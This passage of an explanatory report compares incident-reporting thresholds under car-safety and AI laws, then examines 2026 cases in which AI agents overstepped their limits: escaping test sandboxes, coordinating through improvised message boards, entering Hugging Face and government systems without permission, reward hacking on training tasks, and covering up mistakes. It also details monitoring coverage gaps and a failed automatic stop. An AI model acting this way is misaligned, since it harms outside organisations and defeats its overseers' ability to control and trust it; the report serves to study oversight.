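| A death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| A vehicle needs towing | Report within five days | No report |
| Property damage above $1,000 | Report by the 15th of the next month | No report |
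| Less damage, but the automated vehicle struck something or was the only vehicle involved | Report by the 15th of the next month | No report |
| Less damage, and another vehicle struck the automated one | No report | No report |
| No physical impact | No report | No report |

A company that fails to report can face a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day. But a near miss without an impact is not a "crash" under the order, so the company doesn't have to report it. The order doesn't require the company to record or examine it either.

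In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA estimated that it would receive 9,574 reports and updates a year, each taking a company about two hours. The total is 19,208 hours, down from 31,319 under the earlier rules. NHTSA declined to add near misses to the reporting requirements because that would increase the burden. After reviewing thousands of reports, it had also concluded that those about minor "fender benders" were less likely to contain information it could act on.

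Carmakers want a higher threshold. Their trade association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), objects that NHTSA's estimate leaves out most of the work, because companies have to review every crash they hear of to find the ones they must report. From 2018 to 2022, companies submitted an average of about 18,000 crash claims and notices a year under a separate rule, compared with the 3,704 Level 2 crash reports that NHTSA expects. The comparison is rough, because many of the 18,000 involved cars without driver assistance. A legal threshold for AI events would likewise limit how many a company reports, but the company would still have to screen the rest.

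The Alliance proposed ending Level 2 reporting and cutting the 30-second window to five seconds. NHTSA rejected both changes because it has used Level 2 reports in many investigations and wants to include crashes that happen just after the system hands control to the driver or while the driver is unsure who is in control.

Consumer Reports (2026), a consumer organisation, thinks the order covers too little. A company must report a crash only after it receives "notice" of it, so one that collects little data may have little to report. Ford, for example, learned of a fatal crash in San Antonio from a social media post two weeks after it happened, and of another in Philadelphia a month after it happened, when federal investigators called. Ford's cars were sending data to the company, but Ford had not designed the system to transmit details of crashes. Consumer Reports wants companies that can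 detect crashes to be required to look for them.

NHTSA replied that notice can come from any source, including news reports and customer complaints. That makes it harder for a company to ignore a crash it has heard about, but doesn't require the company to find crashes it hasn't heard about. NHTSA warns on its web page *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* that companies with better data may report more crashes simply because they know about more. NHTSA also doesn't collect the distance each fleet drives, so nobody can use the totals to compare crash rates.

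### What counts as serious under AI laws

The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach to "high-risk" AI, such as systems that screen job applicants or assess credit. *Article 73* of the Act requires providers to report a "serious incident", which is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of the following:

- a person's death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
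- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The word "indirectly" broadens the definition of a serious incident. If a doctor relies on an AI system's wrong reading of a scan and gives harmful treatment, the system may have indirectly caused the harm. But some harm or breach must have occurred, so if the doctor notices the mistake in time, the provider has no serious incident to report.

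Reporting deadlines range from two to 15 days, depending on what happened, according to the law firm Jones Walker (2025). The provider must also investigate the incident and assess the risk. Other articles of the Act come closer to covering near misses. They require high-risk systems to log events that could help identify a risk, and providers to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform in use. A provider may therefore have to record a near miss, and perhaps examine it, without having to report it.

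The European Commission published draft guidance on these rules in September 2025, along with a reporting template. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) lists the guidance's purposes for reporting, including early warning, accountability and prompt correction. A reporting duty that begins only after serious harm can warn other users but comes too late to protect the first person harmed.

In *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025), the law firm Latham & Watkins expected the final guidance to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026, however, the EU's Digital Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Since Article 73 covers only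 high-risk systems, its reporting duty should have little practical effect before those dates.

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate reporting duties. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm network act legal, lists deadlines of two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The developer must then send an update every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Cybersecurity breaches include cyberattacks and the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. An attack like the one on Hugging Face could therefore be reportable even though it injured nobody.

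California has a much higher threshold. Its SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers of the largest AI models. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, explains that the state's Office of Emergency Services has to set up a way to report "critical safety incidents". The statute defines four kinds:

- someone gains access to a model's weights without permission, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury
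- harm results from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

Developers must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025) notes that California's attorney general can seek civil penalties if a company doesn't comply.

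SB 53 makes some near misses reportable, but only in the deception category, because every other category requires harm. Even then, the developer has to judge whether the deception increased the risk of catastrophe, and deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count. If a developer lost control of an agent and it copied itself to an outside computer without hurting or deceiving anyone, the developer probably wouldn't have to report it.

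The OECD gives governments a common vocabulary by distinguishing incidents, which did harm, from hazards, which plausibly could. It has no reporting duty to enforce. Perset and Aranda leave each country to decide which incidents and hazards its rules should cover, so a government that wanted reports of near misses could require companies to report some or all hazards without inventing a new term.

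| Rule | Must companies record near misses? | Must they examine them? | Must they report them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHTSA's crash order | No | No | No |
| EU rules for high-risk AI | Some, through automatic logs | Partly, through monitoring of performance | No |
| California's SB 53 | No specific duty | No specific duty | Only some cases of deception |
| OECD definitions | No, though they count as hazards | No | No |

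Neither the EU's rules for high-risk AI nor SB 53 would normally require the company to report the agent's attempt to delete a customer database, which a permission check blocked. If the agent worked in an NHS hospital and the database held patients' records, staff would probably have to record the attempt as a patient safety incident.

### Should companies have to report near misses?

TWA Flight 514 supports a lower threshold, because the earlier crew's mistake harmed nobody and would not have counted as serious under most of these laws. One airline knew about the hazard, but the pilots who needed the warning worked for another. AI companies may be in a similar position, because many of them build agents on the same few models. If one bank finds that an agent tends to mistake live databases for temporary files, other banks that use the same model would benefit from knowing.

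Some dangerous behaviour also causes no event that a reporting law covers. In July 2026 NHTSA warned developers that driverless cars were interfering with police and other first responders. Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026) reports that cars had driven into emergency scenes and blocked ambulances. If a car delays an ambulance without touching anything, the order requires no report, even if a patient dies as a result. Defenders of the current threshold could reply that NHTSA identified the pattern anyway. It can investigate incidents that are not crashes, and it also uses complaints and news reports. But bystanders can easily notice a blocked ambulance, while only the company may know about an AI agent's near miss.

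The main argument against a lower threshold is that it would produce too many reports. If the invented service had to report all 10,010 of its daily flags, and each report took two hours as in NHTSA's estimate, its staff would spend 20,020 hours a day on reports. That is more than NHTSA expects the whole car industry to spend in a year. Regulators would also have to read the reports, nearly all of which would describe harmless runs. Reporting only the serious runs that the monitor catches would take about 20 hours a day.

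A duty to report near misses could also discourage companies from looking for them. Legal deadlines generally begin when a company learns of an event, so better monitoring creates more work and more legal risk. If journalists or regulators judged companies by the number of events they reported, the most careful company might look the most dangerous. A high reporting threshold has the same problem to a lesser degree, as the late discovery of the Ford crashes suggests, but near misses are easier to overlook because no victim will complain.

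Voluntary reporting avoids part of this problem. The Air Charter Safety Foundation, which runs a voluntary reporting programme for private and charter flights, argues in its *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* that people describe their own errors more fully when a report can't lead to punishment. The programme collects near misses that fall below the threshold for a federal accident investigation. But the foundation singles out only its two largest categories as statistically reliable. These are flying at the wrong altitude and coming too close to other aircraft, which together produce hundreds of reports a year.

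*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examines nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries and considers how mandatory thresholds and voluntary channels could work for AI. Regulators could require reports of serious harm and let companies report near misses to an independent body that can't punish them, as pilots do with ASRS. This might work less well for AI companies than for pilots, because a pilot who reports a mistake gains some protection from a penalty, while a company that reports a near miss may reveal a weakness to customers and competitors. The body would therefore have to offer companies something in return, such as early warnings about faults that others have found.

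A law can also require reports of near misses without asking companies to judge what might have happened. NHTSA already does this to some extent. If an automated car knocks over a cyclist who gets up unhurt, the company must report it within five days, because hitting a cyclist is dangerous whatever the outcome. Companies must also report airbag deployments, for much the same reason. A company can check whether either event happened, and both are rare enough for NHTSA to read every report.

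A rule for AI agents could use equally simple facts, such as an agent escaping its sandbox, entering an outside system without permission, or trying to delete a live database. If the hypothetical service's agents tried to delete a database twice a day, reporting each attempt would take about four hours. The list would miss any danger legislators had not thought of, and they would have to update it as agents gained new abilities.

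## What happened when AI developers faced this problem in 2026?

In 2026, agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing got out of their sandboxes and into other organisations' computers. OpenAI staff had noticed and investigated several odd events in the weeks before the worst incident. Most of the detail comes from the companies, which know more than anyone about what happened but also have reputations to protect.

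### OpenAI's coding agents

In March, OpenAI reported on five months of monitoring the coding agents that its own staff use. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes a monitor based on the GPT-5.4 Thinking model that had screened tens of millions of runs. It reviewed each run, including the agent's reasoning and tool calls, within 30 minutes of the run ending, and gave suspicious runs a category and a severity level. About 1,000 runs set off moderate alerts, which OpenAI passed to its safety and security teams. Many of these came from employees deliberately provoking the agents. No real run reached the highest level, reserved for behaviour such as scheming, in which a model pursues a hidden plan.

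If "tens of millions" means 30 million, OpenAI had one moderate alert for every 30,000 runs, or about seven a day. At ten minutes each, one person could read those in little more than an hour. The invented service's monitor flags one run in a thousand, so OpenAI's monitor may be much more precise. But a company can also keep its queue short by setting a high threshold for alerts, and outsiders can't easily tell which explains OpenAI's low rate.

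At least one case led to a fix, as reviewing near misses is supposed to do. An agent got an "Access is denied" error and tried several ways around it before switching to an approach that respected the restriction. OpenAI found that its own instructions had encouraged the agent to try workarounds, so it changed the wording. Similar cases became less frequent but did not stop, and OpenAI could see that the fix was incomplete only because it kept counting them.

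Less than 0.1% of the coding traffic ran outside the monitor, mostly in custom or local setups. Out of 30 million runs, that could be as many as 30,000. These runs are not a random sample, since people who build their own setups may be doing unusual work.

OpenAI also said it could not yet confidently measure how many bad runs the monitor missed in ordinary traffic. The monitor had flagged every case that employees reported on their own, but employees are most likely to report what is easy to notice. The monitor also scored perfectly on a test in which an agent tries to sabotage code changes, though OpenAI acknowledged that the test was easier than real use.

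By the rule of three, finding no top-level cases in 30 million runs puts their rate below one in 10 million, provided the monitor would recognise every case. If it would recognise only a tenth of them, the upper limit rises to one in a million, the same as the rate of serious runs on the invented service.

The most important gap in monitoring was outside the coding traffic. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) explains that the company had focused its monitoring of agents' reasoning on internal coding rather than on research work such as training and evaluation. OpenAI was not running this monitoring on the evaluations that led to the attack on Hugging Face, so a low number of alerts from the coding agents was no evidence about the agents that caused the most trouble.

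### The warnings before the Hugging Face attack

The attack began during ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran the test with some safeguards off to measure the most its models could do. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, without internet access.

Agents had begun to ignore both limits weeks earlier, during training. On 12 May, an agent that needed a missing file left a note in a shared store of software packages, asking for the file. Other agents found notes like this and added their own, so the store became a message board. By 26 May, some agents had also reached the internet without permission.

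A request for a missing file does about as little actual harm as an anomaly can, but it deserved more attention for its potential harm, because agents that can exchange notes can combine what each has discovered.

The technical report and OpenAI's shorter account from the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), show that staff had several chances to act.

| Date | What staff noticed | What followed |
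|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July incident did not learn what this meant |
| 27 June | A security tool detected scanning of the research network | On-call staff traced it to ExploitGym and the message board, and advised that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | The package store had crashed, and responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control | They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it |
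| 19 July | A security tool detected unusual use of credentials | Responders began to stop the evaluations and, the next day, found the link to Hugging Face |

The response on 5 July was fast and, from a computer security standpoint, fairly thorough. Responders secured the damaged system within hours, and by the next day they had blocked the weakness and told the software's developer about it. Rebuilding the store also happened to erase the message board. Evaluations resumed on 7 July.

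By 8 July, the agents were back on the internet and had set up a new message board. They broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer asking whether its data was safe. OpenAI took three more days to find evidence that its own agents were involved.

The repair of 5 July removed one way for agents to get past their limits but did not change their tendency to look for others. A second message board appeared about a day after the evaluations restarted, which was a sign that the repair had failed. But the leaders of the response did not know about the first board, so they had no reason to watch for a second.

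### Where the response failed

Detection failed during the attack. The agents were on the internet for 11 days before an alert led anyone to stop them, and the victim noticed the intrusion first.

Detection had worked before the attack, however. Staff saw the message board in late May, and the alert of 27 June came two weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face. The on-call staff correctly identified the evaluation and the channel, but they made a mistake in triage because they underestimated what the activity could lead to.

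That mistake is easier to see now than it was in June. An agent in a cybersecurity test is supposed to look for weaknesses, so a network scan may have looked like normal test activity. Whether the decision was reasonable also depends on how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless. If on-call staff had seen a hundred harmless scans that month, it was reasonable to let one more continue. But they also knew that the agents were using an improvised message board, which was not part of the test.

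The most serious failure was probably in escalation. Between late May and early July, at least two groups at OpenAI found the message board, but the leaders responsible for the July response were not aware of it or its significance. One group had evidence that supposedly isolated agents were cooperating, and another had evidence that agents had taken control of a server. Together, these facts would have been a good reason not to restart the evaluations two days later.

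The volume of alerts does not explain this failure. The staff had only a handful of warnings, not 10,010 flags, when they missed the important one. They opened most of the warnings and learned a good deal, but nobody brought the findings to someone who could see the pattern and stop the work. Hiring more people to read alerts might therefore have gained OpenAI nothing.

As with NASA's O-rings, people examined a fault, dealt with part of it and carried on. But this case is a weaker example of the normalisation of deviance, because OpenAI's leaders hadn't grasped that the message board existed and so had not accepted it.

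OpenAI's explanation is that new kinds of agent behaviour don't fit neatly into its categories of safety and security incidents. This is plausible, because a security engineer who finds a compromised server will want to secure it, while an alignment researcher would ask why the agents attacked it. OpenAI is now writing rules that require staff to escalate certain behaviour, including unauthorised coordination between agents, and that specify which teams must respond and who can stop a run. These rules would have applied to the first message board whether or not it had done any harm.

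OpenAI's two accounts differ slightly on how much blame it deserves. The technical report says some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while the shorter account says they "should have". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) takes the harsher view in its headline. The evidence for "should have" is good for 27 June and 5 July, when responders had a specific evaluation to examine. It is weaker for the first notes in May, which nobody could have recognised as the start of an attack on another company.

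### What the small faults had in common with the attack

After the attack, OpenAI reviewed millions of earlier runs to find out where the behaviour came from. The results are some of the best evidence so far that minor anomalies in AI can share a cause with a serious failure.

The main cause was reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward in a way the developer did not intend. During training, for example, one agent that was supposed to recreate a piece of software copied the original instead and received a high reward, so training reinforced the behaviour. OpenAI found that this cheating became more common during training that contributed to the model behind most of the attack. The agents that entered Hugging Face were also trying to cheat, since they were looking for solutions to their test.

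In one of the training runs that OpenAI examined, the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed fairly constant, but the rate of more serious cases, such as sharing data that an agent should not have shared, rose sharply. A company that reopens a known kind of anomaly only when its total rises would have missed this increase. To catch it, the company would also have had to track severity within that kind.

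There was also a clue in the tasks. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some may have been impossible. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely as any other to come up there:

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

Drug regulators make the same kind of comparison between a medicine and a side effect. It requires only a list of tasks and a count, and it suggests two fixes. Developers can remove broken tasks, or train agents to report that a task is impossible and stop. OpenAI says it is giving agents more reward for reporting and stopping. But the company could make the comparison only after it had found the message board and understood that the board mattered.

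However, cheating is common in training, and most of it is simple, such as looking up an answer on a public website. OpenAI searched for the origins of one attack and found them, as investigators of disasters usually do. This shows a shared cause in this case, but not that each instance of cheating is a useful warning. A developer that tried to investigate every instance would run out of staff long before it found the few that lead to a break-in.

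The rates also depend heavily on the setting. In a later test, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym fell more than 100-fold when OpenAI used ChatGPT's normal instructions and controls. Customers were therefore much less likely to encounter this behaviour than the people running the evaluations, but OpenAI had better monitoring for customer use than for evaluations.

### Anthropic's search of its past runs

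The Hugging Face attack prompted Anthropic to search its own records for similar cases. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Investigate Tens Of Thousands Of AI Incidents*, Anthropic found three. In each, Claude models reached the internet from a misconfigured cybersecurity test and gained unauthorised access to real systems.

Anthropic's ordinary monitoring was unlikely to catch the three incidents. It covered only a random 0.2% sample, a figure the company reportedly disclosed in its August risk report. If each incident had been a single run, the chance of the sample including at least one would have been about 0.6%. The chance would be higher if each incident involved many runs, but it would take about 347 bad runs in total to reach 50%.

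Anthropic found the three break-ins by searching for a particular kind of event after another company's disclosure gave it a reason to look. This supports the case for developers sharing near misses with each other. The search came after the break-ins, though, so it could help prevent only later ones.

Outside reviewers have since found gaps in the developers' monitoring, including delays before people read what the monitors flag.

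### A fast alert and a slow stop

By September, OpenAI was much better at noticing problems. On September 20, an internal research model in training contacted an outside chatbot that it should not have been able to reach. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security incidents* reports that an alert went out within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. An automatic stop should then have ended the run, but it failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until engineers stopped it by hand.

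| Step | July attack | 20 September |
|---|---|---|
| From unauthorised contact to the alert that led staff to act | 11 days | Up to 15 minutes |
| From alert to acknowledgement | Not published | 3 minutes |
| From then until the activity stopped | OpenAI began stopping evaluations the same day | 2.5 hours |

Stopping the run took about ten times as long as detecting the problem. If OpenAI's 30-minute rule for pausing activity after a severe alert applied here, the run continued about two hours past the limit.

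An agent can do a lot in two and a half hours. In July, agents went from running code on one part of Hugging Face's system to administrator-level access across several clusters of its machines in less than 13 hours. A monitor that can only raise an alarm records the damage but can't prevent it on its own.

The event of 20 September probably did little actual harm, since the model had only contacted a public chatbot. OpenAI still paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. In June, its on-call staff had let a run continue after finding more alarming behaviour. The attack on Hugging Face had evidently changed what the company regarded as minor. But the pause also came during a week of disclosures about agents on government websites, so the September event may not have been the only reason for it.

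OpenAI has also tested its newer monitoring on the July attack. In August, it said the monitors it had by then would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI replayed the attack in October, after introducing its four-layer system, and got a similar result.

The replay was an easy test even for a known case. OpenAI says it used what it learned from the investigation to help its monitor recognise the behaviour in the incident. The replay also doesn't show how many false alarms the monitors would produce at the same settings.

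The replay also tests alerting, the step that had worked. OpenAI received an alert two weeks before the break-in, much earlier than the one in the replay, and staff decided to let the run continue. A replay can show that an alert would have gone out, but not that anyone would have acted on it. In the rule for deciding when a review is worth doing, it measures the monitor's recall but not *q*, the chance that a review leads to a repair in time.

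A developer could measure *q* with an unannounced drill. It would plant a harmless copy of a serious case, let the alert go to whoever is on call, and time how long the run takes to stop. A drill before 20 September might well have revealed that the automatic stop did not work.

### Searching 50 petabytes of old records

After the attack, OpenAI began the most expensive attempt to review everything, searching its records for other things its agents had done without permission. By 30 July it had found that agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services, according to eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (2026). None of these intrusions was as serious as the one at Hugging Face. Zahn's *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents* reports that OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations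 by 26 September.

The News International's *OpenAI reveals new detail on Australia Medicare hack probe* (2026) puts the cost at more than $500,000 a day and says that a person would need 66 million years to read all 50 petabytes. That works out to about 24 characters a second, an ordinary reading speed, without breaks. OpenAI therefore uses AI to search the records month by month for signs of particular actions, such as entering or changing a website without permission, using a password or obtaining sensitive credentials.

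If the review lasted 100 days, it would cost at least $50 million, or about $1 per gigabyte. At the invented service's price of $10 each, $500,000 a day would pay for 50,000 human reviews a day. Those reviews would still cover little of the 50 million gigabytes.

The search has been slow to find some serious cases. On 18 June, an agent got into a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI took 84 days to notify the agency that runs it. The same month, agents entered a New South Wales government website and obtained non-public historical bushfire data. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026), citing the *Guardian*, says that OpenAI discovered this on 29 September and told the state government after a 48-hour review.

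In the New South Wales case, OpenAI took about three months or more to discover the access and two days to check it, so faster human review would have saved the state very little time. A monitor running in June might have saved months, because it would have checked that day's activity at the time instead of leaving it to be found later among 50 petabytes of records. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted that the company had not been as fast as it would have liked. He blamed the volume of logs and the need to work with the organisations affected.

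OpenAI notifies other organisations if its agents' activity exposes a possible weakness, even when it isn't clear that the information involved was private. Kitson (2026) points out in *Investigation into AI hacks costs OpenAI over half a million dollars a day* that a notice doesn't necessarily mean that an agent compromised a system or stole data. Some of the 100 organisations may therefore have spent time looking into a harmless visit by an agent.

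This trade-off is sensible. A false alarm might take up a few days of a security team's time, while failing to notify an organisation could leave a real weakness unfixed. Alert fatigue is also much less of a problem for the recipients than for OpenAI's reviewers, because most organisations will receive very few notices. However, the low threshold moves some of the triage from OpenAI to organisations that never agreed to take part in its tests.

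The cost of the search is a reason to keep logs and screen risky work by machine at the time, but not a good reason to have people read every event as it happens. OpenAI could not have identified most of these organisations without the logs, however much it spent, and it might have needed to search far less if it had screened more widely.

### What "tens of thousands of incidents" counts

On 26 September, Mills reported tens of thousands of incidents, a count that includes any episode in which a model took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. The models' actions ranged from evading safeguards and setting up message boards to hijacking websites. Some incidents came from tests in which the companies were trying to make their models misbehave. Mills's unnamed sources expected the total to grow.

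Each of the 2026 figures counts something different, so comparing this number with the 1,000 alerts that OpenAI reported in March doesn't show that misbehaviour had become at least ten times as common.

| Number | What it counts |
|---|---|
| About 1,000 | Moderate alerts in five months of OpenAI's internal coding runs, many of them provoked |
| 3 | Past cases in which Anthropic's models entered real systems from misconfigured tests |
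| 6 | Examples of concerning behaviour that OpenAI disclosed in September |
| More than 100 | Organisations that OpenAI notified, whether or not its agents had compromised them |
| Tens of thousands | Problematic episodes in tests and real use at more than one company, including failed attempts |

OpenAI announced on 16 September that it would start reporting cases of misalignment, and it gave six examples. According to Mother Jones, these included models covering up mistakes, making up data and moving files onto the open internet without permission. Other developers may learn more from six explained cases than from a total in the tens of thousands, but only if OpenAI chose the cases for their importance and not because they were easy to disclose.

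The large total also has no denominator, so it doesn't measure how often models misbehave in ordinary use. It could fall just because a company ran fewer tests or stopped looking.

People in the industry disagree about whether companies can prevent more incidents like these. Mills's sources say that some at OpenAI see the attack on Hugging Face as a one-off, because the testing was unusual and controls have improved. Other executives and researchers doubt that companies can prevent all such behaviour, since a capable model may find a method that no human had thought of. The number of incidents can't settle this, because it doesn't show how many causes there are. A few repairs could prevent thousands of incidents if most come from a few habits that models learned in training, such as cheating on impossible tasks. But if the incidents have thousands of separate causes, developers still have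 most of the work ahead of them.
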